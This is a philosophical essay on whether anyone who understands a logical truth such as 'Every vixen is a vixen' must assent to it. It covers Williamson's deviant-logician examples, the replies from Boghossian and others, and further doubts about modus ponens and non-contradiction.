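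Stephen rejects an earlier step of the proof than Peter does. He accepts the move from line 2 to line 3, because if "*a* is a vixen" is true then it is certainly true. But he doesn't accept line 4 for every *a*. When *a* is a borderline ancestor, he gives "If *a* is a vixen, *a* is a vixen" the value 1/2, even though the inference from "*a* is a vixen" to itself can never lead from truth to untruth.

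### How much depends on Kleene's table

Stephen's doubt would disappear if he adopted the rule for "if" used by Jan Łukasiewicz, who published the first explicit system of three-valued logic in 1920. As *Many-Valued Logics*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, explains, "If A, then B" gets 1 under this rule unless B has a lower value than A, in which case it gets 1 minus the difference. For the borderline ancestor, A and B are the same sentence, so their values don't differ and the conditional gets 1. Every clause is then true, and so is "Every vixen is a vixen".

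A and B can each take three values, which gives nine combinations. Kleene's rule and Łukasiewicz's agree on eight of them and differ only when A and B are both 1/2, which is the case Stephen's argument uses.

Stephen can defend his choice. Under Łukasiewicz's rule, "If this ancestor is a vixen, it is not a vixen" also gets 1 when the ancestor is borderline, because both parts have the value 1/2 and so the value again does not drop from the first part to the second. Most people would be reluctant to call that sentence true, and Kleene's rule gives it 1/2.

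But under Kleene's rule, no sentence built from simpler ones with "not", "and", "or" and "if" is true in every case just because of its form. If all the simplest parts have the value 1/2, the whole sentence does too, because 1 − 1/2 is 1/2 and so are the larger and the smaller of 1/2 and 1/2. Paoli and St. John, who work on proof systems for Kleene's logic, express this by calling the logic "theoremless". Stephen can still reason, since he has rules for getting from some sentences to others, but he has no logical truths of this kind to start from.

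Other theories of vagueness would also let him accept the sentence. He could say that a vague sentence is true if it is true wherever we draw the line between vixens and other animals. "Every vixen is a vixen" passes that test, because wherever we draw the line, everything on the vixen side is on the vixen side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that we can read the 1/2 in Kleene's tables as "both true and false" instead of "neither". Somebody who read it that way and accepted every sentence that was at least true would accept this one, although he would also think it false.

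A person can believe that borderline cases fall between truth and falsity and still accept "Every vixen is a vixen", as many do. This doesn't affect Williamson's argument, which requires only that someone like Stephen could exist, not that the sentence really is doubtful. Philosophers who understand each other well often choose different truth tables, and some of those choices are mistaken.

### The argument

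With both men described, the argument is short.

1. Peter and Stephen understand the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen".
2. They have considered it, and neither of them assents to it.
3. There could be people like them.
4. So it is not necessary that whoever understands the sentence assents to it.

One exception is enough, so if Stephen turned out not to be a good example, Peter would still do, and the other way round.

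The third premise is the safest. In *Defending Understanding-Assent Links*, a reply to Williamson, Warren (2021) regards it as obvious that we can conceive of a situation of this general kind. He thinks that even philosophers who distrust arguments from conceivability to possibility should trust this one.

The second premise says that Peter and Stephen do not assent, and this must be more than the kind of pose Peirce complained about. They came to their doubts through theories they believe, and they would give the same answer to a friend in private. Their doubts also affect how they reason. If Peter found "Every vixen is a vixen" used as a step in a proof, he would object that the author had just assumed that foxes exist. Stephen would object to a proof about the ancestry of foxes that relied on "If this animal is a vixen, it is a vixen". Unlike the man with the gamekeeper and the book, neither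 of them is confused about whether the two occurrences of "vixen" stand for the same animal.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Williamson asks us to imagine that each man is a native speaker who has published articles defending his view of how "every" works, and who insists that he means by it what everyone else means. Notes from the University of Notre Dame quote Williamson as saying that the men seem like most philosophers, competent in their own language but "a bit odd in some of their views". A critic can reply that anyone who rejects this sentence must have misunderstood "every", however well he otherwise speaks. Warren defends the links, and to keep one for this sentence he has to raise some doubt about the men's understanding.

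If the first premise is right, the argument extends to thoughts. Peter understands the sentence, so when he reads it he considers and rejects the thought that every vixen is a vixen. The proposition is then not metaphysically indubitable, at least under the guise of that English sentence. A defender might say that Peter still accepts the same proposition under another guise, because he agrees that nothing is a vixen without being a vixen. This reply doesn't work for Stephen. He assigns the value 1/2 to "This is a vixen and it is not a vixen" when he applies it to a borderline ancestor, so he won't say that nothing is both a vixen and not a vixen.

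Defenders of the link sometimes fall back on the claim that anyone who understands the sentence is *disposed* to assent to it, even if an odd theory gets in the way. If this means that the person would assent after further thought or argument, we can stipulate that no amount of argument would change Peter's mind, or Stephen's. Defenders might instead mean that some unconscious part of Peter's mind is disposed to accept the sentence, even though Peter rejects it. This depends on an unproven theory of how human beings reason. Even if the theory is true, it presumably describes a contingent fact about our brains, and a necessary link has to hold for thinkers with other brains too.

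### What Williamson leaves standing

Williamson thinks that "Every vixen is a vixen" is true and that both men are wrong. Peter is wrong about both "every" and foxes, and because foxes exist, the sentence is true even on his own theory of "every". Stephen is wrong if, as Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994), vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On that view there was a first vixen, though nobody could ever know which animal she was. "Is a vixen" then has the value 1 or 0 for each ancestor, so every clause in Stephen's calculation gets 1, and so does the whole sentence.

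The argument works whether or not Williamson is right about this, because either way somebody who understands "Every vixen is a vixen" doubts it. If Stephen's theory is mistaken, he is a competent speaker who doubts a truth. If it is correct, the sentence isn't true, and he is right to withhold assent from it.

It doesn't follow that either man has a good reason for his doubt. Someone could give up the understanding-assent link and still hold that people who know the sentence in the normal way know it just by understanding it, which might make it normatively indubitable. Williamson replies that this depends on what "understanding" refers to. If it refers to the state of understanding the sentence, Peter and Stephen are in that state and don't know that every vixen is a vixen. If it covers everything in a particular person that makes up her understanding, including her skill at logic, then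 she knows the sentence by understanding it and applying her abilities to it, which is how people know any sentence.

The second half of this reply is stronger than the first. People often fail to believe things they have ample justification for believing, so Peter's refusal doesn't show that his understanding gives him no justification. The Notre Dame notes acknowledge that a link between understanding and justification is harder to refute than one between understanding and assent.

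The examples of Peter and Stephen also don't settle whether other sentences are indubitable. A defender of indubitability could instead propose "If there are any vixens, every vixen is a vixen." Peter can accept this, since he thinks the "if" part is false. Stephen still can't, because he gives the first part the value 1 and the second 1/2, so the whole sentence gets 1/2.

Suppose the defender tries "Every prime number is a prime number" instead. No number is a borderline case of a prime, so Stephen has no objection. Peter accepts it too, as long as he believes in numbers. A doubter would have to be someone who shares Peter's theory of "every" and thinks there are no numbers. Denying that numbers exist doesn't require a conspiracy theory, since some philosophers do so after careful argument.

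The defender can then combine the two changes and propose "If there are any prime numbers, every prime number is a prime number." Neither Stephen nor either Peter has any reason to doubt this, so Williamson would need another doubter, perhaps someone with an unusual theory of "if". He would also need new doubters for other laws of logic, such as the rules for "if" and "and". Williamson's method is to look for a theory on which the candidate fails and then imagine a competent speaker who believes that theory, but two successes with one sentence don't guarantee that such a theory exists for every sentence.

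## Whether the doubter has misunderstood the words

Peter denies that every vixen is a vixen, and Stephen won't say that it is true. Most people who hear about them suspect that the two men don't know what "every" means. If that is right, neither of them has doubted that every vixen is a vixen, because neither has managed to consider it, and the proposition may be indubitable after all.

### Changing the subject

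The best-known version of this reply comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he imagined someone who proposes a new logic in which "and" obeys all the laws we associate with "or", and "or" obeys all the laws we associate with "and". This person accepts "Grass is green and snow is purple", because one half of it is true. Nobody would think he had discovered something about "and". He has just swapped two words. Quine thought the same thing happens, less obviously, when a logician says that a sentence and its negation can both be true. The logician believes he is talking about negation, but "when he tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject". (This sits oddly with Quine's earlier view that no statement is immune to revision.)

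To apply the idea to Peter and Stephen, we look for a translation on which each man is saying something sensible. When Peter says "Every F is a G", we can take him to mean "There are Fs, and every F is a G." When he denies "Every vixen is a vixen", then, he is only denying that there are vixens, which is silly but isn't an error in logic. On Kleene's rules, Stephen's "Every vixen is a vixen" is true exactly when "vixen" has no borderline cases, so we can take him to mean "Everything is either definitely a vixen or definitely not one", which many sensible people would refuse to assent to.

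But a translation of this kind is available for almost any mistake. Tyler Burge described a man who says he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so he is wrong. We could make him right by taking his "arthritis" to cover similar pains elsewhere in the leg. But if his doctor told him that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, he would naturally take this as a correction, and it could only be a correction if he had been talking about arthritis all along. So even if a translation would make a speaker's remarks true, that doesn't show he meant what the translation says.

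Warren's distinction between revolutionary and hermeneutic deviance marks another difference between Quine's swapped words and Peter's "every". A revolutionary wants people to start using a word in a new way, and may well be changing the subject. A hermeneutic deviant, like Peter or Stephen, has an unusual theory about how people already use the word. English speakers happily say "Every trespasser will be prosecuted" when there may never be any trespassers. Peter would have to explain this evidence away, just as his opponents would have to explain away the oddness of a childless man saying that all his children are asleep. If Peter had given "every" a private meaning, he could ignore how other people use it.

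### Logical words as rules of inference

Quine's remark doesn't explain why accepting a law of logic should be part of understanding a word, but philosophers called inferentialists have an explanation. You can't teach a child "and" by pointing at something, as you can with "vixen". Knowing what "and" means is plausibly a matter of knowing how to reason with it. Someone who understands it can infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear", an inference logicians call conjunction elimination.

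Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), proposed that to have the concept of conjunction, a thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling", meaning that they strike him as compelling in themselves and not because he has worked them out from something else. Paul Boghossian hoped to use a similar idea to explain how we know the basic truths of logic. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, he calls a proposition "epistemically analytic" if people can justifiably believe it merely on the basis of understanding it. If understanding "and" consists partly in being disposed to make certain inferences, and those inferences are justified, then understanding the word directly gives us logical knowledge.

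Boghossian's *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020) suggests that to understand "all", a thinker must find the inference from "All Fs are Gs" to "This F is a G" compelling. Both doubters pass this test. On Peter's theory, "Every F is a G" implies more than it does on the modern reading, so he will conclude that this F is a G. Stephen will too, because on Kleene's rules, if "Every F is a G" and "This is an F" are both true, "This is a G" must be true.

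To count Peter and Stephen as misunderstanding "every", an inferentialist also has to require the rules for inferring an "every" sentence, which the two men reject. Peter won't infer "Every F is a G" from "Everything is such that, if it is an F, it is a G". Stephen rejects conditional proof, the rule that lets you suppose A, derive B, and conclude "If A, then B". If an inferentialist insists on these rules, then the logicians who followed Aristotle in inferring "Some F is a G" from "Every F is a G" apparently lacked our concept of "every", as does anyone today who shares their view. It seems more natural to say that they had a different theory of it.

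### Williamson's replies

Williamson begins his answer to the charge of misunderstanding by distinguishing between having a false theory of a word and using the word deviantly. His real-life example is the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published an argument against modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "If A, then B" and "A" to "B". Many inferentialists think using this rule is part of understanding "if". McGee is an expert on conditionals who publishes in the best journals and defers to nobody about what "if" means. He may be wrong about conditionals, but that doesn't show that he can't use the word "if", just as a physicist's mistake about neutrinos doesn't show that she can't use the word "neutrino".

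A theory of "if" is bound to affect how the theorist uses the word, so someone might object that logic is different. Williamson accepts the effect but argues that unorthodox use at one point can be offset by orthodox use at many others. He takes this from Quine's epistemological holism, the idea that the standing of a belief depends on its place in the person's whole system of beliefs. Peter uses "every F" as everyone else does whenever he believes that there are Fs, which is nearly always. Stephen's use is also more normal than it sounds. He won't say that every vixen is a vixen, but he will say that every vixen alive today is a vixen, since the borderline ancestors are long dead and so the "if" clause is false of them. If asked to check that every window was shut, either man would do it properly.

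But normal use at other points would prove nothing if each speaker's words meant whatever his own habits made them mean. Williamson holds that they don't, drawing on Burge and Hilary Putnam, who argued that what a person's words mean depends partly on the society around him. Burge's patient means arthritis by "arthritis" because he takes part in a shared practice of using the word. Burge concluded that the patient understands the word incompletely. Williamson goes further and holds that anyone who takes a full part in the practice understands the word fully, even if he has some strange opinions. People in the practice don't have to use the word in exactly the same way, as long as there is enough connection between their uses.

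Wikforss (2009), in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, argues that Williamson can't say how much is enough. Some odd remarks do show that a speaker means something different, and an appeal to the community doesn't tell us which ones. Defining the community as people who speak the same language is circular, because we wanted to know when two people speak the same language. Nor is contact with a community necessary for sharing a concept, as Williamson agrees, since two people who have never had any contact can both have the concept of a vixen. Warren adds that if vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, as Williamson thinks, a satisfying account of how use determines meaning seems impossible even in principle.

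These are serious gaps in Williamson's theory of meaning, but they weaken his examples less. We can usually tell that a friend with an odd opinion is still speaking English, even though nobody has a complete theory of what makes it so. Peter and Stephen seem to be clear cases of this, so we can judge them without a theory that also settles the unclear cases.

### The assent that a theory holds back

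Defenders who think that some unconscious part of Peter's mind still accepts the sentence might look to psychology for support.

Williamson cites pooled data from psychology experiments on reasoning, in which 97 percent of participants endorsed modus ponens but only 72 percent endorsed modus tollens. Modus tollens is the inference from "If A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". For example, if this animal is a vixen, then it's female; it isn't female; so it isn't a vixen.

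The figure for modus tollens counts against any simple link between understanding a logical word and accepting the valid inferences that involve it, since it would be absurd to conclude that more than a quarter of the participants didn't understand "if". An inferentialist can reply that only modus ponens is part of the meaning of "if", and that modus tollens is a consequence people have to work out. The 97 percent figure for modus ponens fits this reply. But if understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens, the inferentialist must put the other 3 percent's answers down to inattention or some other slip. That may well be right, but the data can't establish it, because a participant who slipped and a participant who rejected the rule would give the same answer.

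Even if every participant had endorsed modus ponens, that would have been evidence only that it is psychologically indubitable. The experiments also didn't test people who, like McGee and Peter, have a theory. If Peter said "yes" to the vixen sentence whenever someone rushed him and "no" whenever he had time to think, we would learn that he has a habit he disapproves of, but he would still doubt the sentence on reflection.

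Boghossian proposes a subtler link between understanding and assent that doesn't depend on how human brains work. It requires only that a person who understands a proposition have an *underived* disposition to assent to it, one that doesn't rest on any other beliefs. A prisoner in handcuffs may still be disposed to hit out although he can't. Similarly, a logician's theory may stop her from assenting to a proposition she still finds compelling when she considers it by itself.

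Williamson replies that such dispositions are often habits, which people can lose. A logician who has rejected an inference for years may stop feeling any pull towards it, just as people overcome a common fallacy or the prejudices they grew up with. She can still remember what the pull was like, predict that others will feel it, and explain to them why she thinks they are mistaken.

Boghossian calls this logician Vanna and describes her progress in two stages. At first, she rejects conjunction elimination because she thinks it fails in some remote field such as quantum mechanics, but she still sees why people are tempted to infer that Mary ate the apple from the premise that Mary ate the apple and the pear. Later, she can't see why anyone would accept that inference, apart from social indoctrination. Boghossian doubts that she still has our concept of "and" by this point. He had argued in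 *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* (2011) that Simon, a deviant logician of Williamson's, was not an intelligible counterexample to the same rule. In Boghossian's view, being an expert doesn't settle whether someone has the same concept as the rest of us. Einstein was an expert on simultaneity, but Boghossian thinks that "simultaneous" in special relativity expresses a new concept, on which two events are simultaneous only relative to a third thing.

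Boghossian also argues that if Vanna's sophisticated theory isn't part of what persuades us that she understands "and", we should be able to leave it out. Williamson would then have to describe a child with no views about logic who learns "and" for the first time, never finds it at all plausible to go from "the apple and the pear" to "the apple", and yet has clearly mastered the word. Boghossian doesn't think anyone can describe such a child.

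The child is a good challenge, because it is hard to imagine what would show that she had learned "and" rather than some other word. But Vanna isn't in the child's position, because she learned the word normally. Williamson (2020), in *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again*, gives the example of a mathematics novice who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake. Suppose the mistake is thinking that (*a* + *b*)² is always *a*² + *b*². The student loses an underived disposition and understands squaring at least as well as before. Boghossian could answer that a disposition to make mistakes was never part of understanding squares, whereas conjunction elimination is part of understanding "and", but that claim about "and" is the point in dispute. The Einstein example isn't decisive either, since it seems just as natural to say that he discovered something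 surprising about simultaneity.

It's hard to say who wins this exchange, but the question of indubitability doesn't depend on it. In the first stage, Vanna understands "and" by Boghossian's own standard, yet she rejects the principle that whenever "A and B" is true, A is true. She has reasons for refusing assent, and she would object to a proof in quantum mechanics that relied on the principle. So she doubts it, and Boghossian allows that this is possible. His link guarantees at most that the principle will still *seem* right to her when she considers it by itself. She can doubt it anyway, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still seem unequal to people who have measured them and don't believe they are unequal.

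### Full understanding

Another fallback is that the link holds only for people who fully understand a word. Burge's patient only partly understands "arthritis", and perhaps the same is true of Peter and "every".

Boghossian uses this idea to answer a case from the philosopher Paolo Casalegno. Mary has a cognitive disability that leaves her unable to make any inferences, but she can describe what she sees with sentences like "The box is red and the book is blue". Casalegno thought we would naturally take her "and" to mean what ours does. Boghossian replies that the link between understanding and inference concerns an expert's full mastery of a concept, and that a person can possess a concept without having mastered it. He also doubts that the example would work for a word like "if", since it isn't clear what describing a scene with "if" would involve. Finally, he suggests that there may be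 several ways to master a word, so that a thinker must be able either to make the inferences or to describe scenes correctly. If so, mastering a word doesn't require making any particular inference.

Williamson objects to the distinction because experts like McGee have full understanding if anybody does. Gurpreet Rattan and Åsa Wikforss try to answer him in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*. They agree that it isn't intuitive to call such experts' understanding incomplete, but they think there is a theoretical reason to do so. Williamson himself says that hard disputes in logic force us to examine the words and thoughts we are reasoning with. Before Stephen's critics can rule on the vixens, for instance, they have to assess rival theories of vagueness. Rattan and Wikforss argue that this sort of reflection clarifies the concepts we were already using, and that an expert whose understanding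 can become clearer in this way did not fully understand them before.

This may be a good account of how philosophers make progress. But by this standard it's doubtful that anyone fully understands "every", because the theory of the word is still in dispute. The account also doesn't make any proposition indubitable, because metaphysical indubitability concerns every thinker who *grasps* the proposition, and a person can do that without an expert's mastery of it. Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he couldn't believe it without grasping it. So if Peter understands "every" incompletely but well enough to consider whether every vixen is a vixen, his doubt is a counterexample. Rattan and Wikforss don't claim otherwise. They describe Williamson's argument as "devastating" against strict links, and the link they defend allows people to understand without assenting.

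### Agreement with the rest of what we say

Wikforss thinks Williamson is right that no single sentence is a test of understanding, but wrong to separate understanding from belief altogether. She uses another of Burge's examples, a man who says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. He may simply have the wrong word for orange juice. But he might instead work at a zoo and have unusual habits, or a quack may have sold him an expensive miracle cure called orangutan juice. To decide whether he means orangutan by "orangutan", we have to see whether the rest of what he says adds up to a reasonable set of beliefs about orangutans. If what he says deviates radically enough and no plausible story explains it, he doesn't understand the word in the standard way.

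Wikforss notices that Williamson always supplies such a story. Peter has his theory of "every" and his conspiracy theory. Williamson does the same with an example from Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson. They pointed out that if someone says his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe him, but if he says the three-year-old is an adult, we conclude that he doesn't know what the words mean. Williamson's speaker believes that some three-year-olds are adults, and he explains away the contrary evidence with makeshift theories, such as that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen in order to vote, or that the polluted local water slows development.

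Williamson says the stories only make the speakers easier to follow, and that native speakers with no theory could show the same pattern of assent and dissent. Wikforss asks us to imagine such a person, who questions "Every vixen is a female fox" and the inferences connected with it without ever offering a reason. She sees no inclination to call that person competent.

She seems to be right about this person, and Williamson's own work offers her view some support. Rattan and Wikforss point out that the last chapter of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* contains a theory of what fixes the content of a person's thoughts. On that theory, the correct interpretation of someone is the one that credits them with the most knowledge. Williamson's example is Emanuel, who believes he can read character in faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms a string of false beliefs about her character that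 happen to be true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen. His beliefs are still about Celia, because he is in no position to know anything about Elsie. Rattan and Wikforss argue that a theory like this does connect understanding with belief, although it applies to a person's whole system of thoughts and not to any one sentence.

If Wikforss is right, a person can doubt only so much while still meaning what we mean by our words. But there is no single sentence he has to accept, and she says her view allows for errors such as Peter's and Stephen's.

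### Justification without assent

A defender might claim only that understanding gives everybody a good reason to assent, even if it compels nobody to. In *Postscript*, Boghossian reflects on twenty years of debate and distinguishes two views that he thinks he had conflated. On the Constitutive view, being disposed to assent to a sentence is part of understanding it. On the Basis view, understanding the sentence is separate from that disposition and can serve as a person's reason for assenting.

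By the time of the postscript, Boghossian had turned against the Constitutive view, though he still thought Williamson had failed to refute it. The view is plausible only for a limited range of words, such as logical ones. It is hard to say why a disposition should be justified just because it is part of having a concept, and Boghossian had himself published counterexamples to the general claim. His deciding reason was that people can't tell by introspection which of their dispositions make up their concepts. On the Constitutive view, then, a person's justification would be hidden from her, and he doesn't accept that justification can be hidden.

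The Basis view has its own difficulty with experts, which Boghossian credits to Ernest Sosa. Most people who understand "Anyone who knows *p* believes *p*" accept it, but a few specialists on knowledge fully understand it and deny it. If both groups have the same understanding, it is unclear why that understanding would justify only those who accept the claim. In the 2020 reply, Boghossian answers that it gives both groups a justification, but the dissenters' theoretical misgivings prevent them from appreciating it. Williamson objects that the justification is unavailable to an expert who has lost every inclination to accept the claim.

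Boghossian also came to think that understanding alone can't explain everything people know without observation. Everyone knows that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. But someone could have either concept without the other, so the knowledge doesn't seem to be contained in either. He now thinks that rational intuition, a state in which a proposition just seems true, may explain such knowledge. Williamson says he can't find any such state in himself, apart from his beliefs and inclinations to believe, and he suspects others can't either.

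In *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, Crispin Wright (2023) reviews *Debating the A Priori* (2020), a collection of exchanges between Boghossian and Williamson. He thinks both went wrong by assuming that if certain inferences define a concept, whoever has the concept must make them. On his view, to grasp a concept is to know what its correct use involves, and someone can know that without making the inferences. Most people today understand "Boche", an old insult for Germans, and know what people who use it take for granted about Germans, but they neither draw those conclusions nor are disposed to.

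Wright thinks this saves part of what Boghossian wanted. We have a general duty to use our language in keeping with the concepts it expresses, unless we have a reason not to. People who reason in the standard way with "if" are therefore blameless by default, and McGee needed an argument before he could depart from that practice. Wright admits that being blameless is less than having evidence for a conclusion. He also reports Boghossian's suggestion, made in conversation, that logical concepts may require a closer connection between grasp and practice than other concepts do, though Wright found no discussion of this in the book.

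That suggestion has some merit, since it's hard to see how anyone could know what follows from a sentence without being able to reason, and reasoning means making inferences. But someone who makes most ordinary inferences can still reason while refusing to make one of them.

On Wright's account, the doubters understand and are free to doubt. The Basis view has the same result, though it may seem to leave the proposition normatively indubitable, because having a justification for a belief doesn't rule out good grounds for doubting it. A traveller who has read in a timetable that the train leaves at nine has a justification for believing it, but a notice on the platform could still give him a good ground for doubting it.

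### What it would take to rule out the doubter

A theory of meaning that makes "Every vixen is a vixen" impossible to doubt must hold that nobody can have the thought without accepting it. The acceptance must be the thinker's considered view and not just an inclination, or Vanna in her first stage would be a counterexample. Any grasp of the thought good enough to let someone consider whether it is true must require this acceptance, and the requirement must hold for this particular thought and for every possible thinker. Of the philosophers discussed here, only a strict inferentialist comes close to holding all of this.

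Such a theory gives strange results when people change their minds. Suppose Peter accepts the sentence on Monday, adopts his theories on Tuesday and gives them up on Wednesday. According to the strict theory, on Tuesday he loses the thought that every vixen is a vixen, and on Wednesday he gets it back. When he says on Wednesday, "Yesterday I doubted that every vixen is a vixen, and I was wrong", he is mistaken about his own past, since he didn't have that thought to doubt. The theory also implies that his friends, who argued with him about it on Tuesday and got relevant answers, were not really disagreeing with him.

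Williamson also complains more generally that an innovative thinker may tomorrow have intelligible reasons for questioning what looks like a conceptual truth today, and that a language that ruled out such doubts in advance would limit what its speakers could learn from criticism. He regards this as a form of dogmatism. Warren denies that accepting understanding-assent links is dogmatic, and an inferentialist can reply that a speaker who comes to distrust the rules for "every" can always stop using the word and introduce another with better rules. But then the innovator has to describe every criticism of a basic rule as a proposal to talk differently, whereas Peter thinks he has found a mistake in what people believe.

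A defender could stipulate that nobody grasps the thought unless he accepts it. But a flat-earther could stipulate the same for "The earth is flat", and then nobody who grasped that thought, in his sense of "grasp", would doubt it.

Even if a strict link did hold, the proposition wouldn't have to be true. Wikforss points out that, according to many philosophers, competence with a vague word such as "old" involves accepting that a tiny difference in age can't separate someone who is old from someone who isn't. That principle leads to the sorites paradox, so nearly everyone who works on vagueness thinks it is false. If both views are right, understanding the word "old" involves accepting a falsehood.

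## Other laws of logic as candidates

A defender of indubitability can concede the one sentence that Peter and Stephen doubt and propose another law of logic instead. If someone doubts that law too, the defender can propose a weaker claim, which should be safer because fewer theories conflict with it. For each candidate, the question is whether someone who understands it could hold a coherent theory that leads them to withhold assent.

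### Modus ponens and the 1980 election

Modus ponens (from "If A, then B" and "A", infer "B") already has a real doubter in McGee. His best-known example is the American presidential election of 1980. Shortly before it, the polls had the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

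1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that:

3. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

But nobody who had seen the polls had reason to believe that. If Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter.

Suppose the chances were 70 percent for Reagan, 29 percent for Carter and 1 percent for Anderson. Line 1 is then certain, because Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans with any chance, and line 2 is 71 percent likely. To judge line 3, we set aside the cases in which Reagan wins. Anderson has 1 of the remaining 30 points, so line 3 seems to be about 3 percent likely. But in an ordinary argument by modus ponens, when "If A, then B" is certain and A is 71 percent likely, B should be at least 71 percent likely.

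The usual reply is that the context shifts. When we hear "If Reagan doesn't win", we consider the possibilities that are still open and ask what happens in the ones where he loses. The words "If a Republican wins" rule out Carter in line 1, but he is still a possibility in line 3. So "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" expresses one proposition inside line 1 and a different one by itself, and the argument only looks like modus ponens. Another reply is that "If A, then B" means only "Not A, or B". Line 3 then amounts to "Reagan or Anderson will win", which is 71 percent likely, even though line 3 sounds odd.

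McGee still counts as a doubter even if the first reply is right. The reply implies that he took the same words in two ways without noticing, rather like the man who thought there were two Paderewskis. But he doubts a general principle, that whenever "If A, then B" and "A" are true, "B" is true, and he considers that principle under a single guise and withholds assent from it. If the reply is right, his doubt is a mistake caused by misjudging an example.

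McGee doubts modus ponens only in cases where one "if" sits inside another. He doesn't dispute "If it's a vixen, it's female; it's a vixen; so it's female." His example therefore leaves a defender free to propose that modus ponens is indubitable when A and B contain no "if".

### Simon and the word "and"

Conjunction elimination, the step from "A and B" to "A", looks even safer, and Williamson invented a character, Simon, who doubts it. Like Stephen, Simon thinks that sentences about borderline cases have a status between truth and falsity, but he disagrees with Stephen about "and". He accepts Kleene's second set of truth tables, now called the weak tables, on which a sentence with an indefinite part is always indefinite as a whole, just as a column of figures with one illegible entry has no total.

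Simon's other unusual view is that a sentence is acceptable as long as it isn't false. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, Simon thinks nobody is wrong to call him bald.

Together these views conflict with conjunction elimination. Let A be "This brick is a vixen". In a counterexample, "A and B" passes while "A" fails. "A" fails only when its value is 0, which leaves three of the nine lines in the table.

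| B | Value of A | Value of B | Value of "A and B" | Acceptable to Simon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This living vixen is a vixen" | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| "This borderline ancestor is a vixen" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| "That other brick is a vixen" | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

On the middle line, Simon accepts "This brick is a vixen and this borderline ancestor is a vixen" but not "This brick is a vixen." Stephen would never do this, because his "and" takes the lower of the two values, which here is 0.

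Boghossian, who thinks Simon is unintelligible, has a point about how strange that line is. A subtler difficulty is that the proposition Simon doubts probably isn't the one people have in mind when they call conjunction elimination obvious. Simon agrees that whenever "A and B" is *true*, A is true, because on his tables "A and B" has the value 1 only if both halves do. He also accepts "If A and B, then A", read as "Not both A and B, or A", because on the middle line it has the value 1/2. But he rejects the rule that anyone who may accept "A and B" may accept A. For doubt about the more obvious proposition we need Vanna, who thinks that in quantum mechanics "A and B" can be true when A isn't.

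Simon could also doubt the more familiar principle if he read 1/2 as "both true and false". The conjunction in the middle line would then be both true and false, while its first half would be only false. It's hard to see why he would read 1/2 that way, since an illegible figure is nothing like a figure with two values. But some philosophers think some sentences have two truth values.

### Sentences that are both true and false

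The law of non-contradiction, which Aristotle called "the most certain of all principles", can be stated as "No statement is both true and false." The best-known argument against it uses the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false." If the Liar is true, then it is false, because that is what it means. If it is false, then its description of itself is correct, so it is true.

Someone like Stephen will answer that the Liar is neither true nor false. That answer doesn't resolve "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it isn't true, which is how it describes itself, so it seems to be true after all. The philosopher Graham Priest concludes that such sentences are both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) credits Priest and Richard Routley with coining "dialetheism" in 1981 for the view that there are true contradictions.

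The standard objection is that one true contradiction would make everything true. Suppose that L is both true and false, and take any sentence, such as "The moon is made of green cheese."

1. L.
2. L, or the moon is made of green cheese. (This follows from line 1.)
3. Not L.
4. So the moon is made of green cheese. (Lines 2 and 3.)

Priest rejects the last step. Line 2 is true because L is true. Normally, "Not L" would rule out the first half of line 2 and leave only the second. But for Priest, L is false as well as true, so its falsity doesn't rule it out. His 1979 system, the logic of paradox, uses the same tables as Stephen, with 1/2 read as "both" and counted as a way of being true. On these tables, the Liar can't be used to prove unrelated sentences about the moon.

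The same tables show how someone could doubt even the narrow version of modus ponens that McGee did not dispute. Let A be the Liar, with value 1/2, and let B be "The moon is made of green cheese", with value 0. Read as "Not A, or B", the conditional "If A, then B" has value max(1/2, 0) = 1/2, so it is true (and false). A is also true, but B is simply false. Priest answers that "if" must mean something stronger than "not A, or B", but a dialetheist who preferred the simpler reading could reasonably give up modus ponens instead.

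It is difficult to say whether Priest doubts the law of non-contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts every sentence of the form "Not both A and not A". When A is the Liar, that sentence has the value 1/2, so it is both true and false. Priest thinks the law is true and that it has exceptions. He doubts it on Salmon's first definition, which counts believing a proposition's negation as doubting it, but not by the stricter test, because he never withholds assent.

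We can imagine a dialetheist, less accommodating than Priest, who clearly doubts the law. She agrees with him about the Liar, but when asked whether no statement is both true and false, she says, "No, the Liar is," and refuses to say yes as well. She treats the law as most people treat a generalisation with a counterexample. Stephen's doubt is different. He agrees that no statement is both true and false, but he won't assent to "Not both A and not A" when A is about a borderline ancestor.

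### Aristotle's demand for a definite meaning

Aristotle thought that nobody could really disbelieve the law of non-contradiction. Heraclitus might say that a thing both is and is not, but in Aristotle's view people need not believe what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* points out that one of Aristotle's arguments for this is bad, because he confuses believing that something is not so with not believing that it is so. Someone who believes that the Liar sentence is not true may, like Graham Priest, also believe that it is true.

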